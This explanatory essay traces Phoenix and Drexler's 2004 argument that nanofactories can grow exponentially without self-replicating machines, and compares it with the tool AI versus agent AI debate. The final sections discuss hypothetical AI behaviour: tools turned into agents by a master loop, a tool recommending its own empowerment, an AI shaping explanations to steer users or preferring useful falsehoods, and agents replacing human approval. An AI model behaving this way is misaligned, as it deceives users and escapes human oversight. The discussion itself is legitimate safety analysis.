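# Phoenix and Drexler's "Safe exponential manufacturing" and its parallel with tool AI and agent AI

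## From self-replicating assemblers to fixed factories, 1981 to 2003

"Safe exponential manufacturing" is a short paper by Chris Phoenix and Eric Drexler, published in the journal *Nanotechnology* in June 2004. It concerns molecular manufacturing, the proposed construction of products by nanoscale machinery that guides reactive molecules into place. Since the 1980s people had feared that this technology would depend on tiny self-copying machines, which might escape and consume living matter, a scenario nicknamed "grey goo". Phoenix and Drexler argued that this fear applied to an outdated design. Factories full of nanomachinery could repeatedly double their own capacity (the "exponential" in the title) without containing any machine that could copy itself on its own. People who think about AI cite the paper because Drexler made a similar argument in 2019. In a model he called Comprehensive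 AI Services, he held that very capable AI does not require an autonomous agent that improves itself. How closely the two cases match depends on the engineering behind the first, which took about twenty years to settle.

### Why one machine makes almost nothing

Ordinary manufacturing handles atoms in bulk. In *Engines of Creation 2.0*, a later edition of the 1986 book that made molecular manufacturing famous, Drexler placed flint axes and silicon chips in the same tradition because making either one moves atoms by the trillion. A ribosome, the cell's protein-making machine, instead links small molecules into a chain one at a time, in the order that a strand of RNA specifies. Drexler compared it to the machine tools of the 1950s, which cut metal under the control of a punched tape. He took ribosomes as proof that a programmable molecular machine can exist. But protein is a poor engineering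 material because it stops working when dry, freezes when cold and cooks when hot. He therefore expected engineers to use protein machines only as a first step, to build machines out of tougher materials.

He had set out the physical argument in 1981, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a book-length survey of machines that copy themselves, quote its central step. Heat makes the parts of a typical structure vibrate, but only by a modest fraction of the distance between atoms, so a mechanical arm could hold a molecular tool steady enough to choose the exact spot where a bond forms. In ordinary chemistry molecules meet by chance in a liquid. Here the arm's position would decide which ones meet. A fabricator is a single programmable device of this kind, whether it floats free or sits in a factory. (Drexler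 later came to prefer the term "atomically precise manufacturing" for the whole field. In a conversation with him that Open Philanthropy (2015), a grant-making organisation, wrote up, the new term and the old one are roughly synonymous.)

Nobody had built a fabricator, and even in theory a single one would be too slow to be of much use. Phoenix (2003) pointed out in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* that a fabricator handling a million atoms per second would need more than a billion years to make a gram of product. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, so it would take 5 × 10¹⁶ seconds, or 1.6 billion years. Making the gram in an hour would require about 14 trillion fabricators working in parallel.

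One machine would need more than 400 million years to build 14 trillion fabricators at a rate of one every thousand seconds. If every new machine also builds others, the number doubles each round, and 44 rounds are enough. At a thousand seconds per round, that takes a little over twelve hours. Early designers relied on self-copying for this reason. They also had biology as a model. The Foresight Institute's *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004), a press release from the organisation Drexler co-founded, traces the early focus on self-replication to the biological analogy in the 1981 paper.

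### The assembler and its arithmetic

*Engines of Creation* (1986) described the assembler, a self-contained molecular builder that could copy itself. In Drexler's description, which Freitas and Merkle reprint, a box supports a stubby arm a hundred atoms long. A device behind the box reads a tape made of a bumpy molecule and translates the bumps into arm movements and tool changes. Conveyors bring in molecules for fuel and building material. Drexler allowed about a million atoms for each arm and roughly 100 million for a simple onboard computer, for a total of under 150 million in the whole replicator. He then assumed a billion to leave a wide margin for error.

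A machine of a billion atoms that assembles a million atoms per second copies itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, roughly as fast as a bacterium in good conditions. In ten hours, a machine that did all the copying alone would make 36 copies. If every copy also copies itself, the population doubles 36 times to 2³⁶, or 68,719,476,736, which Drexler gave as "over 68 billion". If the atoms weigh about as much as carbon atoms, all these machines together weigh little more than a milligram. Thirty more doublings, which take a further eight hours or so, bring the mass past a ton, in line with Drexler's remark that the replicators would weigh a ton in less than a day. He continued the calculation until they outweighed the Earth, and added that the chemicals would run out long before then.

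The replicator in this calculation floats in a bottle of chemicals that suit it, a condition that matters a good deal for what came later. Drexler wrote in the same passage that assemblers "will not replicate by themselves" and need materials, energy and instructions. The calculation is in the book's fourth chapter, on abundance, and describes a method of production.

The warning in chapter 11 concerns a different machine, one that needs no bottle. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, quotes the passage at length. Drexler warned that artificial "plants" with leaves no more efficient than the solar cells of the day could crowd out real plants and fill the biosphere with inedible foliage. Tough, omnivorous artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. He explained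 that the replicators need not be grey or gooey, and that the name "grey goo" was meant to suggest that something able to obliterate life might still be less inspiring than a species of crabgrass. He concluded that "we cannot afford certain kinds of accidents with replicating assemblers", and thought a simple laboratory accident might be enough to cause such a disaster.

Readers soon treated the two machines as one. An October 1987 editorial in the home-computer magazine *Compute!* repeated the figure of 68 billion replicators in ten hours, but said they built copies of themselves from "air or mud". Drexler (2004) recalled in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, an article for a British newspaper on higher education, that he had sketched a worst case to cause some alarm, because he feared that the promise of cures and clean energy would blind the public to the dangers. He had not expected swarms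 of self-replicating "nanobugs" to become the popular picture of the whole field.

### The factory in *Nanosystems*

By 1992 Drexler's own main design was quite different. Chapter 14 of his technical book *Nanosystems* covers manufacturing systems and works through one example in detail. As Freitas and Merkle describe it, small organic molecules enter in solution, and a sorting mechanism picks them out and orients them. Belts in molecular mills then carry them past stations that each repeat one chemical operation, producing small building blocks. Robot arms join these into larger blocks, larger arms join those, and so on through ten stages, each with bigger and slower machinery than the one before. An hour after the start, the system has produced an object of about a kilogram and 20 centimetres.

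This repeated joining, called convergent assembly, can build large products from molecules in surprisingly few stages. In Drexler's example, robots put together a car from a thousand pieces, each of which smaller robots had put together from a thousand smaller pieces, and so on, with ten levels between the car and its molecules.

No device in the factory can copy itself; a sorter only sorts, and a mill station repeats one reaction. But if the factory can make every kind of part it contains, it can make a second factory. Freitas and Merkle estimate that this would also take about an hour, since the factory weighs about as much as its product. Growth can therefore still be exponential, with one factory becoming two after an hour and about a thousand after ten, if somebody keeps supplying and running them all. The assembler could reproduce despite being smaller than a bacterium, whereas here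 only the complete factory can. The Foresight Institute compares a part removed from the factory to a light bulb out of its socket, since both are inert.

A second change concerned the instructions. The assembler of 1986 carried its complete plans on board, as do living cells and the self-copying machines that the mathematician John von Neumann had described decades earlier. *Nanosystems* suggested sending the instructions in from outside, for example as pulses of pressure in the surrounding fluid. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle developed the idea under the name "broadcast architecture", in which one central computer holds the plans and sends each step to a great many simple constructors, which carry it out as they receive it. Freitas and Merkle write that this makes the constructors smaller and simpler, lets the operator switch them to a new product at once, and makes them "inherently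 safe" because none can function alone. They add that the safety is clearest when the central computer is a large object under direct human control. The safety therefore depends more on separating the constructors from their instructions than on preventing copying, since a constructor under broadcast control may still build another while the signal lasts.

In 2000 the company Zyvex presented a micron-scale design in which robot arms build more robot arms. As Freitas and Merkle explain it, one small arm picks up ready-made parts, which technicians have laid out at exactly the right places, and assembles a second arm on a facing surface. The two build two more, the four build four, and so on until arms cover both surfaces. The number of arms grows exponentially, as with the assemblers in *Engines of Creation*, but every part, all the power and every command come from outside. Freitas and Merkle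 quote designers who preferred to call this kind of process "exponential assembly", because "self-replication" could lead people to confuse it with living things.

In 2004 Drexler wrote that studies of molecular manufacturing had begun discarding small self-replicating systems "more than a decade ago". That is a fair description of the main line of design, but some work on assemblers continued, so readers who still pictured them in the 1990s had some reason to. Freitas and Merkle report that *Nanosystems* also contains a minimal assembler that floats in a liquid and has about a hundred moving parts and 20 million atoms. Around the same time Drexler described a replicator that builds its copy inside a tube and then releases it. By a calculation that Freitas and Merkle reproduce, such machines would number in the trillions after little more than ten hours, though they too would need a special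 chemical bath. In 2004 Freitas and Merkle were still working on an assembler with broadcast control.

### Phoenix's nanofactory

*Nanosystems* left out much of the factory's design, including its physical layout and how its robots would be controlled. In October 2003, Phoenix, then director of research at the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a small policy group, tried to fill these gaps with a design for a nanofactory. This desktop-sized machine holds many fabricators in fixed positions and supplies them with materials, power and instructions from outside.

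In Phoenix's design, each fabricator builds one "nanoblock", a cube 200 nanometres across and about as big as the fabricator itself. Simple robots then join eight blocks into one block twice as wide, and larger robots repeat the step with the resulting blocks. After nineteen rounds, the product is about 10.5 centimetres across and contains 8¹⁹ nanoblocks, or roughly 1.4 × 10¹⁷. At the lowest level, a few thousand fabricators share one computer and include enough spares that a few failures do no harm. According to Freitas and Merkle's summary of Phoenix's calculations, a factory measuring 1 metre by 1 metre by half a metre, and weighing perhaps 10 kilograms without coolant, would make 4 kilograms of diamond-like product in three hours and could duplicate itself in as little as twelve.

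These numbers depend on a component that did not exist. Phoenix said that nobody had a complete design for a fabricator, and he gave his results as formulas into which others could put the properties of a real one. He also departed from *Nanosystems* by setting aside the mills. Each station in them performs a single operation, so a factory might need a very large and hard-to-design set of them. He instead assumed a general-purpose fabricator that could make devices about as complex as itself, and he discussed how to work up from one such fabricator to a full factory. This change bears on safety because no component of the 1992 factory could have copied itself even in principle, while the individual fabricator in the 2003 version comes close to having that ability. Its fixed position and its dependence on the factory's computer and plumbing restrain it.

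### Public alarm, 2000 to 2003

Hardly any of this reached the public, whose fear of self-replicating assemblers was growing in the same years. In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, published the essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*. He drew on Drexler's warning about grey goo, argued that self-replication set nanotechnology, genetic engineering and robotics apart from earlier dangers, and proposed that researchers give up the most dangerous work.

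That same month, Freitas published the first attempt to quantify the threat. He worked at Zyvex, so he had a professional interest in the technology's reputation. He began with a worst case in which heat, distance and scarce elements imposed no limits. Under those assumptions, a replicator of 70 million atoms that copied itself every 100 seconds could convert the biosphere's usable carbon in about two hours. He then considered these limits. Machines drifting on the wind from one release point would need weeks to cover the globe, although an attacker could shorten this by releasing them in many places. The replicators might also have to wait for sulphur, because their designs use a far greater proportion of it than living tissue contains. The most important limit was the heat they would give off. A population that grew slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C would need some 20 months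 to finish, and a faster one would run hotter and be easier to detect.

Freitas concluded that monitoring could catch every scenario he examined early enough for a defence. He also judged an accidental origin highly unlikely, because a machine able to digest all kinds of living matter would take long, deliberate work or experiments intended to create artificial life. The second conclusion is stronger, because the first depends on somebody building the monitoring system and the defences beforehand.

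Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, raised a different objection in *Scientific American* in September 2001. He argued that self-replicating "nanobots" were impossible because the fingers of any molecular arm would be too fat to work in so small a space and too sticky to let go of the atoms they held. If he was right, grey goo was impossible, but so was the factory, since a fixed fabricator needs the same fingers as a free-floating one. Fixing the machines in place addresses the safety concern but not Smalley's objection about chemistry. The same issue carried Drexler's article "Machine-Phase Nanotechnology" (Drexler 2001). Nine years after *Nanosystems*, the magazine still introduced his work with the promise that "the tiniest robots" would revolutionise manufacturing.

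Novelists did too. In Michael Crichton's *Prey* (2002), swarms of nanomachines escape from a laboratory in the Nevada desert, evolve, and hunt people. In spring 2003, British newspapers reported that Prince Charles feared "grey goo", an expression he later denied using.

In "Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology", published through their centre in January 2003, Phoenix and his colleague Mike Treder assumed that a large, self-contained factory would not run amok, and worried instead about what its owners might make with it. They proposed that nanofactories should be widely available but restricted. A central authority would administer them and control which products they could make, while special design software would let users invent within set limits. The detailed design that Phoenix published that October made the worry more pressing. Treder, in *Nanofactory Design Study Prompts Concern*,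 announced it as evidence that large-scale molecular manufacturing could come more easily and quickly than people had supposed. If a machine can duplicate itself in twelve hours at its owner's command, it is hard for a central authority to keep control once even one unrestricted copy is in private hands.

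## The 2004 paper: its argument, its reception and its critics

Phoenix and Drexler published "Safe exponential manufacturing" on 9 June 2004, eight months after Phoenix's nanofactory design came out. The journal classed it as an opinion article, and the two men offered it as a review of current thinking, so specialists already knew most of the engineering. The paper added an argument about which properties make a manufacturing system dangerous, and whether anyone who only wanted a productive system would have a reason to include those properties.

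### Doubling without self-replication

The argument begins with the output of a single fabricator, which Phoenix and Drexler put at about a nanogram a year. This fits a device that places roughly a million atoms per second. If a useful factory makes a kilogram (10¹² nanograms) an hour, it needs some 9 × 10¹⁵ fabricators, since a year has about 8,770 hours. That is about 2⁵³, or 53 doublings from a single machine. Moving from free-floating assemblers to fixed factories does not reduce this number, so growth by doubling is still necessary.

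Phoenix and Drexler denied that doubling requires machines that copy themselves. They distinguished a self-replicator, which copies itself without outside direction (at least in a prepared environment), from an autoproductive system, which can make a duplicate of itself only with substantial outside help. A blacksmith's tools are autoproductive. They make nothing without a smith, but a smith with a hammer, tongs and an anvil can forge a second set, and two smiths can then forge two more, so the stock of tools can double for as long as there are smiths, iron and fuel. The Foresight Institute described industry as having grown this way, from blacksmith's tools to automated factories, and expected nanotechnology to do the same.

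In a nanofactory, an outside computer, its operators, and supply lines for power and purified chemicals take the smith's place. Rincon's BBC report on the paper, *Nanotech guru turns back on 'goo'* (2004), described how the number of machines would still grow from 1 to 2, 4 and 8 while an external computer sent the instructions. Autoproduction can therefore be just as fast as self-replication. At a thousand seconds a round, 53 doublings take a little under 15 hours. But each round needs materials, energy and commands, so whoever controls the supply can stop the growth at any point.

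### What a runaway replicator would need

In a statement that Freitas and Merkle reprint, Phoenix's Center for Responsible Nanotechnology listed five capabilities that grey goo would have to combine in a single tiny package. It would have to move through the environment, and it would need a shell to keep out ultraviolet light and stray chemicals. It would have to carry a complete set of blueprints and the computers to interpret them. It would also have to break down whatever it found into simple feedstock. Finally, it would have to turn the feedstock into more machinery, which is the only one of the five capabilities that a nanofactory needs.

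Phoenix and Drexler's case rests on the claim that the missing abilities require extra resources without improving the product. A mobile machine has to carry its own power source and means of propulsion, whereas a fixed fabricator draws on a shared supply and makes equally good products. Storing a self-description also takes resources. By Drexler's 1986 figures, about two thirds of an assembler's copying effort would have gone into duplicating its onboard computer, whereas fabricators in a factory can share a computer.

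The chemistry of natural materials is probably the largest burden. If the feedstock is pure, designers can build each mechanism around one known molecule. A machine that feeds on leaves or soil must first sort and break down a huge variety of compounds to get the same carbon that a factory would draw from a tank. The paper's abstract also mentions mutation. Living things can change a little with each copy and still work, but a factory doesn't need designs with that ability, so copying errors would have no obvious way to add up to new abilities.

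Phoenix and Drexler therefore concluded that nobody would produce a runaway replicator by accident. In the Institute of Physics press release, *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), Phoenix said that one could come only from "a deliberate and difficult engineering process". The press release extended the claim to the years before the first factory, when the early machines would be tools unable to operate by themselves. The argument is attractive because the efficient design is also safe. A firm would have to spend money to make it dangerous, so safety doesn't depend on a safeguard that a careless or greedy firm might leave out to save money.

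Phoenix and Drexler accepted that somebody could deliberately build a runaway replicator "with great difficulty and little incentive", and wrote that society can and should prohibit it. They worried more about weapons that do not replicate, because these would be easier to make and more likely to attract investment. Open Philanthropy, which investigated the technology in 2015, guessed that drones and centrifuges for enriching uranium would be among the worst cases. Phoenix suggested to its staff that one country might use force to keep another from acquiring advanced molecular manufacturing. Autoproduction, in which a factory doubles on command, prevents runaway replication but not these dangers, because whoever gives the commands can also use the factory to make weapons in large quantities.

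### Whether Drexler had changed his mind

The Institute of Physics, which publishes the journal, announced a paper that "admits" self-replicating machines are not vital to molecular manufacturing. Rincon reported for the BBC that Drexler had backed away from his famous claim. Drexler complained in *Times Higher Education* on 18 June that the *Sydney Morning Herald* had portrayed him as saying there was nothing to fear from nanotechnology and then, two sentences later, warning about powerful weapons.

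Drexler answered that the change of design was more than a decade old, which is right if one dates it from *Nanosystems*. The safety message wasn't new either, since Phoenix and Treder had written in 2003 that a controlled nanofactory "would pose no inherent danger". In 2004, then, Drexler was taking a twelve-year-old change of design to the general public, under his own name and with press releases.

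Still, the reporters had noticed a real change in how Drexler assessed the risk, as well as in how he presented it. In 1986 he feared a laboratory accident, but by 2004 he and Phoenix had ruled accidents out. Phoenix's centre openly rewrote the 1986 warning to say that what "we cannot afford" is "criminally irresponsible misuse of powerful technologies". Drexler did not retract the physics, however, and told the BBC that the scenario remained "well within the realm of physical law".

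He also took some responsibility for the gap between the design and the public message. Asked what he would do differently, he said he would still have described the dangers, but he would have chosen a duller name than "grey goo", such as "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication", and started talking about desktop factories sooner. He wished readers had pictured a bulky machine with a fan and small rubber feet. He thought the image of swarms had done harm beyond frightening people, because scientists in unrelated fields also called nanotechnology wanted to distance themselves from grey goo, and some did so by denying that molecular manufacturing was possible at all.

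### Factories that copy factories

Freitas and Merkle's survey of self-replicating machines includes both Drexler's 1992 factory and Phoenix's 2003 design, since either could make a second factory. A nanofactory does replicate in this wider sense, and a sceptic could say that "autoproductive" is just a new name for the self-replication that people already worried about.

Freitas and Merkle supply most of the reply themselves. They distinguish the capacity to replicate from the activity of replicating, and note that molecular manufacturing can deliver its broad benefits without any replication taking place. They also treat safety as depending on several independent design choices, including how far a machine controls itself, what it can feed on, whether it moves and whether its design can change. A system restricted on all of these is safe whatever one calls it. The two pairs of authors therefore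 disagree little about the engineering.

It is harder to say how much outside help counts as "substantial". In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler* (2015), Drexler estimated that a nanofactory could make the parts for another one, about a metre in size, in about 1,000 seconds, given enough energy and cooling. He had given the same copying time for the assembler in 1986. He also suggested that people in places without industry could run nanofactories on local materials. A chemical processor would extract the necessary elements, and the air could supply nitrogen, oxygen and carbon. He meant this as a benefit, and customers would want it because it would be useful, but it would also remove one of the differences between a factory and a replicator.

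This somewhat weakens the claim that the missing abilities add only cost. The claim is convincing for a device the size of a bacterium, but some buyers would want a whole factory to be self-sufficient. Somebody would still have to provide power, load the plans and fit the new factory's pieces together, but an owner might like to automate all of these jobs, and it is not obvious at what point the remaining human help would stop being substantial. Phoenix and Drexler show that manufacturers need not build self-replicators, but not that they would always avoid building anything close to one. Even so, a large self-replicator would be much easier to stop, because people could find and unplug a metre-wide machine that copied itself unattended, which they could not do with a cloud of microscopic ones.

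### People who want a replicator

The paper's economic reasoning applies to people who want products. Freitas and Merkle objected that somebody might build free-ranging replicators even if they were undesirable, inefficient and unnecessary. Phoenix's own centre had said much the same. In its statement, the centre said that grey goo had almost no military or commercial value but could be used for blackmail, because cleaning up even one outbreak would be expensive. The centre also worried about irresponsible hobbyists, whom it compared to "script kiddies", amateurs who release computer viruses written by more skilled programmers.

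The comparison with computer viruses is a problem for an argument that relies on replicators being hard to build. Freitas and Merkle recount a visit by the journalist Clive Thompson to an Austrian programmer who had put a virus generator on his website. Thompson typed in a name, answered yes to a few questions about what the virus should destroy, and had a working program. The programmer had to do the hard engineering only once. If a replicator design circulated in the same way, and general-purpose nanofactories were common, building a replicator would be easier for everyone after the first builder than Phoenix and Drexler assumed. Open Philanthropy was highly uncertain how much the technology would help someone make grey goo. It reported that Phoenix thought somebody would probably try eventually, although he and Drexler expected other dangers to arrive much sooner.

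Phoenix and Drexler wanted to prohibit the deliberate construction of dangerous replicators. Freitas had proposed a similar measure in 2000, an international moratorium on experiments with autonomous foraging replicators made of nonbiological hardware, with an exception for software simulations. Freitas and Merkle favoured this kind of narrow ban over a general halt to research, which they thought would fail and would mostly slow the people working on defences. They admitted that a small criminal minority would ignore any ban, so they wanted monitoring and defences ready in advance.

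In 2015, Drexler suggested restricting the factories themselves so that each could make only a narrow range of products. He thought converting a well-designed restricted factory into a dangerous one would be very difficult without tools as capable as an unrestricted factory. He said that ensuring only restricted factories exist is mainly an institutional problem, and conceded that current policy had no effective way to stop somebody from developing nanofactories independently. Protection against deliberate misuse therefore depends on institutions that nobody has set up, unlike protection against accidents, which depends on how the machines work.

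### Whether any of it can be built

All of this assumes a technology that many scientists doubted. Smalley, who had objected that molecular fingers would be too "fat" and "sticky", debated Drexler in *Chemical & Engineering News*. Drexler believed that Smalley was attacking a universal assembler able to make anything, which Drexler had never proposed. Open Philanthropy later consulted five people, including Drexler and Phoenix, and none suggested that the exchange had settled the matter.

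Richard Jones, a physicist at the University of Sheffield, made a more measured criticism two months after the paper appeared. In *The future of nanotechnology* (Physics World, 2004), he accepted that Drexler's rigid machinery broke no physical law, but called it the approach "least likely to deliver results". At the nanoscale, surrounding molecules constantly bombard components and shake them about, which makes close tolerances hard to hold, and surfaces tend to stick to each other. Living cells exploit both effects, but Drexler's gears and bearings would have to resist them.

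Jones also told readers to stop worrying about grey goo, though for different reasons from Phoenix and Drexler's. To make it, engineers would have to design an organism better adapted to the Earth than anything evolution has produced, which he thought unrealistic for at least 20 years. But he also thought the quickest route to advanced nanotechnology was to reuse the machinery of life, for example by stripping down a bacterium. If he is right, some of the first advanced nanomachines may be modified organisms. These can already feed and reproduce without help, and Phoenix and Drexler's argument about factories does not cover them.

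Official reviews did not resolve the question. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, reported in 2004 that it had seen no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible. Open Philanthropy noted that the report gave the subject only two pages and relied on a handful of sources. A committee of the US National Academies looked more closely in 2006. It identified no specific technical flaw in Drexler's calculations, but did not accept them as a basis for prediction. It judged that nobody could yet reliably predict the range of reactions such systems might perform, or their error rates, speed and efficiency, and recommended funding experiments. In 2015 Open Philanthropy still found no consensus, though most of the people it interviewed thought some form of the technology was possible in principle.

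CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, has begun to publish experiments of roughly that kind, with Freitas and Merkle among the co-authors. In an ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope, a fine metal tip moves over a surface, and researchers rarely know exactly how the atoms at its end are arranged. CBN reversed the set-up by using tall molecules on a surface as the tips and a flat-ended silicon probe above them as the workpiece. Each molecule first produces an image of the probe and then, after a voltage has removed its protective iodine atom, reacts with it. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, removed single hydrogen atoms in 27 of 28 trials. They set the voltage to zero for the reaction itself, so the mechanical approach of probe and molecule drove it.

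In May 2026 the company's researchers showed that they could also add atoms. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, removed two hydrogen atoms from a chosen site and pressed a molecule carrying a pair of carbon atoms against it. In 184 of 197 attempts (93%), the pair bonded to the silicon and stayed behind when the probe withdrew. Success rates for more complicated targets ranged from 84% to 97%. The largest pattern was an X of nine pairs, or 18 carbon atoms.

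The following month's results make it clearer why the carbon stays. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, used the same molecule on bare silicon, where it deposited its carbon in only 107 of 197 attempts. In many of the others, it pulled out a silicon atom. The carbon's bonds to the tool and to the silicon are almost equally strong, so small differences in the surroundings determine which breaks. The chemists then replaced a germanium atom in the tool with carbon, for a firmer grip, and shortened the tool's legs. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts.

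Smalley's objection fails, at least for these few reactions, because a single molecule is thin enough to serve as a finger and chemists can adjust how easily it releases what it holds. Damian Allis, a principal scientist at the company and a co-author, presents the work on his page *Frontiers of Longevity Science* as resolving a question of feasibility. It does resolve whether mechanical positioning can make and break chosen bonds between atoms, but whether anyone can build a nanofactory is a much larger question.

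The experiments have begun to measure two of the unknowns that the National Academies listed, the range of reactions and the error rates. If each step succeeds 97% of the time, a sequence of a hundred steps has no mistakes about once in twenty tries. One of Phoenix's nanoblocks, if it were solid diamond, would contain more than a billion atoms. Better tools and repair could close part of the gap, and Blue and colleagues have already removed a stray silicon atom as a first form of error correction. Speed is further from what *Nanosystems* assumed, which was a million operations per second from each device. Cowie and colleagues worked at four degrees above absolute zero, bringing the surfaces together 50 trillionths of a metre at a time and taking a new image after every step. Phoenix and Drexler expected development to begin with tools like this that cannot run by themselves, but a laboratory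 microscope would probably need an operator whether or not they were right.

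## Tool AI, agent AI and Comprehensive AI Services, 2011 to 2019

Phoenix and Drexler had argued that a factory can be highly productive without containing a machine that copies itself. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of the charity evaluator GiveWell, began to argue similarly that a machine can be highly intelligent without acting on its own conclusions. He was assessing the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a computer vastly better than people at every relevant kind of thinking.

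The Singularity Institute expected an AGI to have a utility function, a rule that scores possible states of the world, and to reshape the world to get the highest score. The institute thought nobody would be able to stop the AGI, so it wanted to work out beforehand a "Friendly" utility function, whose results people would like. In his 2012 essay *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky put the chance of disaster above 90%, even if a hundred leading experts had checked the theory before anyone switched the machine on. He thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of machine.

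### Google Maps and the two steps

Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which plans routes much better than he could. It scores possible routes by factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. Google Maps doesn't drive the car, and it has no score of its own that it could raise by tricking the driver.

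He generalised this into a two-step comparison of tool AI and agent AI. Both first calculate, from existing data, which action would most increase some chosen quantity. A tool AI then shows a person the action, its likely consequences and the alternatives, whereas an agent AI carries the action out. Karnofsky wrote that programmers can separate the calculation from what follows it in nearly all existing software, so they could build an AGI and leave out the instruction to carry out the action.

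Karnofsky had already sketched such a program in an email exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the institute. In the public version of the exchange (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011), the program interprets the user's request, goes through every possible action, predicts and scores each outcome, and reports the action with the highest score. Only the prediction step would have to go beyond what people and computers could already do. Karnofsky imagined programmers working out how humans make predictions and running the same method on better hardware.

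He did not accept that self-improvement would turn the tool into an agent. He argued that developers could put a tool through a fixed number of rounds of improvement and get a better tool. If it needed more data, it could list what to collect, and people would collect it. Developers could also use it to study the safety of agents before they built any.

### What a tool leaves unsolved

Tallinn replied that anyone could undo the separation with a "trivial 'master' program" that repeatedly queried the tool for the best action and performed it. In his example, the program queried the tool for which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that such a loop would probably be easy to add, but expected people to avoid adding it while it was unsafe. He worried more that an owner would use the tool's plans to seize power, and both men considered misuse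 a serious danger. So even on Karnofsky's account, tool AI protects people from the machine's own actions without preventing its owner from misusing it.

Tallinn also predicted that rival owners would try to reduce the time their systems spent waiting for a person. *Tools want to become agents*, a short post, adds that the tool itself might recommend becoming an agent. The AI is one of the resources available to someone who asks it for the best plan, so that plan may involve letting it act. The owner could refuse, but would then have to use a worse plan.

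Some people were already turning tools into agents with ordinary software. A system administrator who commented on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* described writing programs that answered a question and, once they did so reliably, letting them act with as little human input as possible. The administrator turned these tools into agents because they were reliable, but said that learning to do this without making a mess had taken many errors.

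Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, replied to Karnofsky in 2012. He thought the separation was much less simple than it looked in English. He argued that a program could not check every possible action, so it would need a search method, which would affect the plans it found. In his example, the Rubik's Cube, it took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that could solve any position in 20. A machine that improved on such results would have to do original research and write new programs, so calling it a single prediction function would greatly understate what it does.

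The reporting step worried him too. If someone asked the chess computer Deep Blue why it had chosen a move, the full answer would be a tree of billions of positions. If an AI recommended a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people might be unable to check that the protein would fold as predicted. Programmers could tell the machine to choose explanations that people understand, but then it would be selecting its words for their effect on the listener. If it scored those words by whether the user ended up with accurate beliefs, it might favour self-fulfilling predictions. If it scored them only by the final outcome, a useful falsehood could score higher than the truth.

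This is a gap in Karnofsky's two steps, because a machine can influence the world through what it displays. A tool is still less dangerous than an agent, because a person can compare its advice with other evidence, get a second opinion or do nothing. Yudkowsky left open whether a planning tool might turn out to be the best design. He argued that building one safely would take much the same specialists as building a safe agent, and that the idea was not obvious enough to make the institute negligent for not having discussed it.

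He also disputed Karnofsky's claim that most software works as a tool. Computers reallocate memory without user approval, cars apply stability control, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People notice the programs that require their input, but much other software runs without it because getting it would take too much time or effort, or add too little.

### Gwern's case for agents

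In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern turned this observation into a general argument that agents will replace tools. Gwern starts with economics and Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the slowest part of a process limits the benefit of speeding up the rest. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading decision, eliminating the machine's half can at most double the speed.

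The faster a program gets, the more its owner gains by not waiting for human approval. Suppose a decision takes two seconds, one for the program and one for the person checking it. Even an infinitely fast program would only cut this to one second. Removing the person would initially double the speed. But once the program is ten times faster, a decision takes 1.1 seconds, and removing the person makes the process eleven times as fast.

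Human input may also stop improving the decisions. In "advanced chess", played by teams of people and computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the program did most of the playing, and people chose among its suggestions. Gwern writes that from around 2007 games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as simple as clicking on the wrong square. People now mostly prepare openings. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents elsewhere, but expects the pressure to adopt them to continue, since customers want to reach their destination, not just get good directions.

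Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent, because a system that chooses its own data and computations learns better. For example, a line of numbered objects might be white up to some unknown point and black after it. To find that point to within a thousandth of the line's length, a learner given objects at random would need to see about a thousand. A learner that can choose which object to inspect starts with the middle one, then repeatedly inspects the middle of the section that must contain the change, and finishes in about ten steps. Gwern applies the idea at many levels. Neural networks can choose which parts of an input to focus on or how long to keep computing, and other programs can choose a network's settings or its entire design.

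AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is his most striking example. It first learned by predicting the moves in records of human games, which made it about as strong as a professional. It then became superhuman by playing against itself, because it could explore positions that never appeared in the records.

This is good evidence that choosing helps a system learn, but Gwern uses "action" broadly. A network that looks twice at part of a picture has not acted on the outside world, and AlphaGo explored positions on simulated boards. Karnofsky's tool could use either method and still leave the final decision to a person. The evidence counts against tools more directly when a system can get the necessary data only by acting in the world. In Gwern's example, a robot arm would hardly ever grip an object by moving at random, so it has to try its best guess, observe the result and adjust.

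Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that agents are at least as capable as tools. An agent can act as a tool by only communicating, so it can match a tool, and it can surpass one where other actions help. He adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when to stop acting, and a long enough future for the benefits of exploring to make up for the losses.

Both conditions matter for safety. An agent may have to take a harmful action to learn that it is harmful, and if the harm doesn't lower its reward, it has no reason to learn to stop. The proof concerns the best performance an agent could achieve, so it doesn't show how often a particular trained agent will refrain from acting when it should. It also doesn't account for Gwern's points elsewhere in the essay that these systems are harder to build and can need much more computing power to train.

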